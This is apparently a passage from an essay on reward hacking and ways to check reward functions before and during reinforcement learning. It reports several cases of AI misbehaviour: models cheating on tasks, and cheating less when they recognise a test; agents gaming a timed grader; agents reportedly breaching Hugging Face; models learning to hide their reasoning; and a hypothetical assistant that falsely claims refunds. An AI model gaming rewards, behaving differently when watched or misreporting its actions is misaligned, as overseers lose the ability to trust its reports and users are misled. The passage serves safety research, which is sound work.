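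Policy tests can also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations based on these failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Releasing the model in stages limited the damage.

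Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the cheating rate from 34 percent to 7 percent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced it only from 57 percent to 53 percent.

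peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single environment. But the model also cheated on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws, although it had almost never cheated on most of the environments in peralice's own benchmark. A low rate in tests designed to tempt a model may therefore overstate how honestly it works elsewhere.

This makes some encouraging results hard to interpret. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports tests by Gray Swan, a startup that assesses AI models. Reward hacking rates ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such a wide range suggests real differences between models, but the rates alone can't show how much of the difference comes from models recognising the tests.

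Comparing rewards partly avoids this problem. An ordinary reward model gives the same input the same score whether or not someone is testing it. It also doesn't act, so a developer can give it descriptions of dangerous behaviour to score without the behaviour taking place. Training a capable policy to see what it does is riskier. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* refers to revelations in the summer of 2026 that OpenAI's agents had gone rogue and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. A developer of systems that can do this has reason to check the reward before training, which is earlier than premise 5 requires.

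### Limiting optimisation

Developers can also accept that the reward is flawed and limit optimization so that the flaws do little harm. They can use a strong KL penalty, stop training early or choose among only a few responses. This may well be enough if they need only a modest improvement on a policy that is already good.

But choosing how much to limit optimisation requires some estimate of how wrong the learned reward is. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues requires an upper bound on the angle between the learned and true rewards, and the guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues requires their correlation. Without such an estimate, a developer has to guess, and may either permit hacking or limit optimisation more than a good reward requires. Developers who limit optimisation therefore still need to compare rewards, although a rough comparison may be enough.

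Penalizing a policy for departing from a reference policy works less well if the reference policy is poor, because the penalty keeps the trained policy close to it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* compared the best of the penalties on visit counts that Laidlaw and colleagues had proposed with a method that corrects the reward, and found that correcting the reward worked better.

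### Repairing the reward during training

The method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), starts with a proxy that a person has written and repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current version of the reward.
2. Sample runs from this policy and from a reference policy, and pair them.
3. Ask people which run in each pair they prefer.
4. Use all the answers so far to fit a correction g(s,a,s′), and add it to the original proxy.

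The pairs show people the behaviour that the current reward encourages. If the boat in the toy race has learned to circle, people see a run of circling beside a run of racing and prefer the racing.

More than one correction would fit that answer. The proxy gives 10 for circling forever and 5 for racing, so either adding more than 5 to racing or subtracting more than 5 from circling would put them in the right order. Adding reward is risky because a mediocre reference run contains poor actions, and the correction could reward those too. PBRR therefore penalises changes to the preferred run's return when the original proxy ranked the pair wrongly. It also penalises changes to either run's return when the proxy ranked the pair correctly. Both penalties are added to the usual Bradley-Terry loss. They fade in later rounds, so the method can still correct a proxy that gives good behaviour too little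 reward.

The researchers tested PBRR in the traffic, pandemic, diabetes and tomato-watering simulators. They averaged results over three training runs and generated the preferences from the true reward instead of asking people. After two corrections, PBRR did substantially better than every alternative except in the traffic simulator, where it matched a method that learned a reward from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat all the alternatives in every simulator. It also did better than its reference policy in all four, and still matched or beat the alternatives when that policy was random.

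Some of the other methods improved and then got worse as they received more preferences, so a developer using them would need the true reward to know when to stop. PBRR was steadier, and new policies trained on its repaired rewards also performed well. In the diabetes simulator, however, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually lowered the true return. The repair had corrected the errors that earlier training exposed, but longer training exposed others.

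The paper proves that if the policy stays the same from one round to the next, it does at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward. The proof assumes that annotators never make mistakes, judge each run by its regret instead of its return, and compare every possible pair of runs from the two policies. Real annotators would not meet these conditions, so the simulations are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

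PBRR is the best-supported alternative to comparing reward functions in advance, but it also includes a comparison. Each round compares the proxy's ranking of the trained policy's runs with people's preferences. This focuses effort on errors that training can reach, which answers much of Turner's objection. However, the policy has to exploit an error before people can correct it, which does little harm in a traffic simulator but could be dangerous with an agent that can attack other computers.

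### Rewards that are programs

Many current rewards come from unit tests, timers and answer checkers, so methods for comparing learned rewards may seem to address the wrong kind of reward. The coding task on which Fable 5.2 cheated asked for a faster program, and peralice found that the model did an unusual amount of work outside the function that the grader timed. Even a perfectly accurate timer would have missed that work.

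A program that assigns a score is also a reward function, so a developer can compare it with another. In this case, the developer could time the whole program as well as the chosen function and look for submissions on which the two results disagree. The results might agree almost perfectly on honest submissions, so the comparison has to include submissions that try to cheat, much as EPIC needed runs that strayed to the far side of the wall in PointMaze.

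People can read a reward program, unlike a neural reward model, so a careful review may find a missing check with less effort than any distance measure. Comparison is less useful when the agent can change the scoring program or find the answer key, as in the METR evaluations. The comparison would need to include those actions, and a developer who has thought of them would do better to block them.

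### What developers said in 2026

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess the model's behaviour. This is close to the rollout method. It can give early warning, but the experiments of Pan and colleagues suggest that smaller runs may miss some failures, because several of their proxies caused a sudden loss only once the policy network was large enough.

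On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that such rigorous arguments are harder to make about AI models.

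Some of OpenAI's guidelines concern rewards directly. thezvi's outline lists automated and manual reviews of datasets, tuning of graders and analysis of earlier training runs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* says the aim is to avoid rewarding hacks during training, and that OpenAI suggests tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. It adds that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should each be able to veto a run, and developers should be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, including its use as a grader.

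The outline doesn't include a distance between reward functions. Tuning a grader could mean comparing its scores numerically with human scores, or reading examples and editing its instructions. The guidelines thus support the general idea of checking the reward early, but not any particular measure.

A fault in some of OpenAI's training runs shows how a simple comparison could help. OpenAI's policy is that graders should not see a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide its intentions. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses runs in which graders saw it anyway, and mentions that Anthropic had made the same mistake. Under the intended reward, changing only the reasoning should not change the score. A developer could test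 this by pairing the same final answer with two different chains of thought and running both through the full grading system. A score difference larger than the grader's ordinary noise would reveal the fault, even if the developer did not have the complete true reward.

By November, OpenAI had added requirements for later stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release, and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. This evidence is mostly about the policy and the safeguards around it. In April, Anthropic's month-long review of its production environments examined the training tasks more directly.

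Outside assessors may soon publish more about training rewards. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a plan by Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, to work inside OpenAI for four months and publish a report on training incentives. One claim it will assess is that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions. OpenAI promises access that includes training data and records of interventions during training. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

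### One reward model and several possible decisions

Suppose a shop wants to train a customer-service assistant that can issue refunds. The shop's reward model picks the better answer in 88 percent of benchmark comparisons. The shop also pays experts to score two sets of answers. It subtracts each prompt's average score, then computes the EPIC distance between the experts' scores and the reward model's.

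The narrow set contains typical answers from the current assistant. The distance on this set is 0.08, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.99. The broad set adds answers from other models, the top-scoring answers from large samples, and answers that people wrote to mislead the reward model. The distance on this set is 0.45, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6.

Gleave and colleagues' work suggests looking for the answers that cause the large distance. Suppose that in these answers the assistant claims to have issued a refund when no refund exists, and that the reward model scores them 2 points above the rest. The current assistant gives such an answer once in every 10,000 responses. If all its other answers have equal scores, the best penalised policy would make these false claims about 0.5 percent of the time at β = 0.5 and about 69 percent of the time at β = 0.2.

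Someone who favours comparison would correct the reward model before training and then measure the distance again. Skalse and colleagues would advise training the assistant in a simulated shop and releasing it only after validation. The validation should check the assistant's claims against the refund records, because someone who reads only the conversation might believe false ones.

A developer who prefers limited optimisation could use β = 0.5 and accept a smaller improvement. Even then, one false claim in every 200 answers may be too many for a shop. With PBRR, annotators with access to the refund records would compare the trained assistant's conversations with the old assistant's, and the correction would lower the reward for false claims. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the developer would tune the grader and describe the problem in the safety documentation, and a senior manager could stop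 the run.

Given Turner's objection, the shop would ask whether training will ever reinforce a false claim. It could, because even the current assistant would produce about 50 false claims if training samples 500,000 answers. If the large distance instead came entirely from strings of random characters that the assistant almost never produces, the shop could reasonably go ahead with a KL penalty, as long as it tested the trained assistant and did not use the reward model to search through unusual text.
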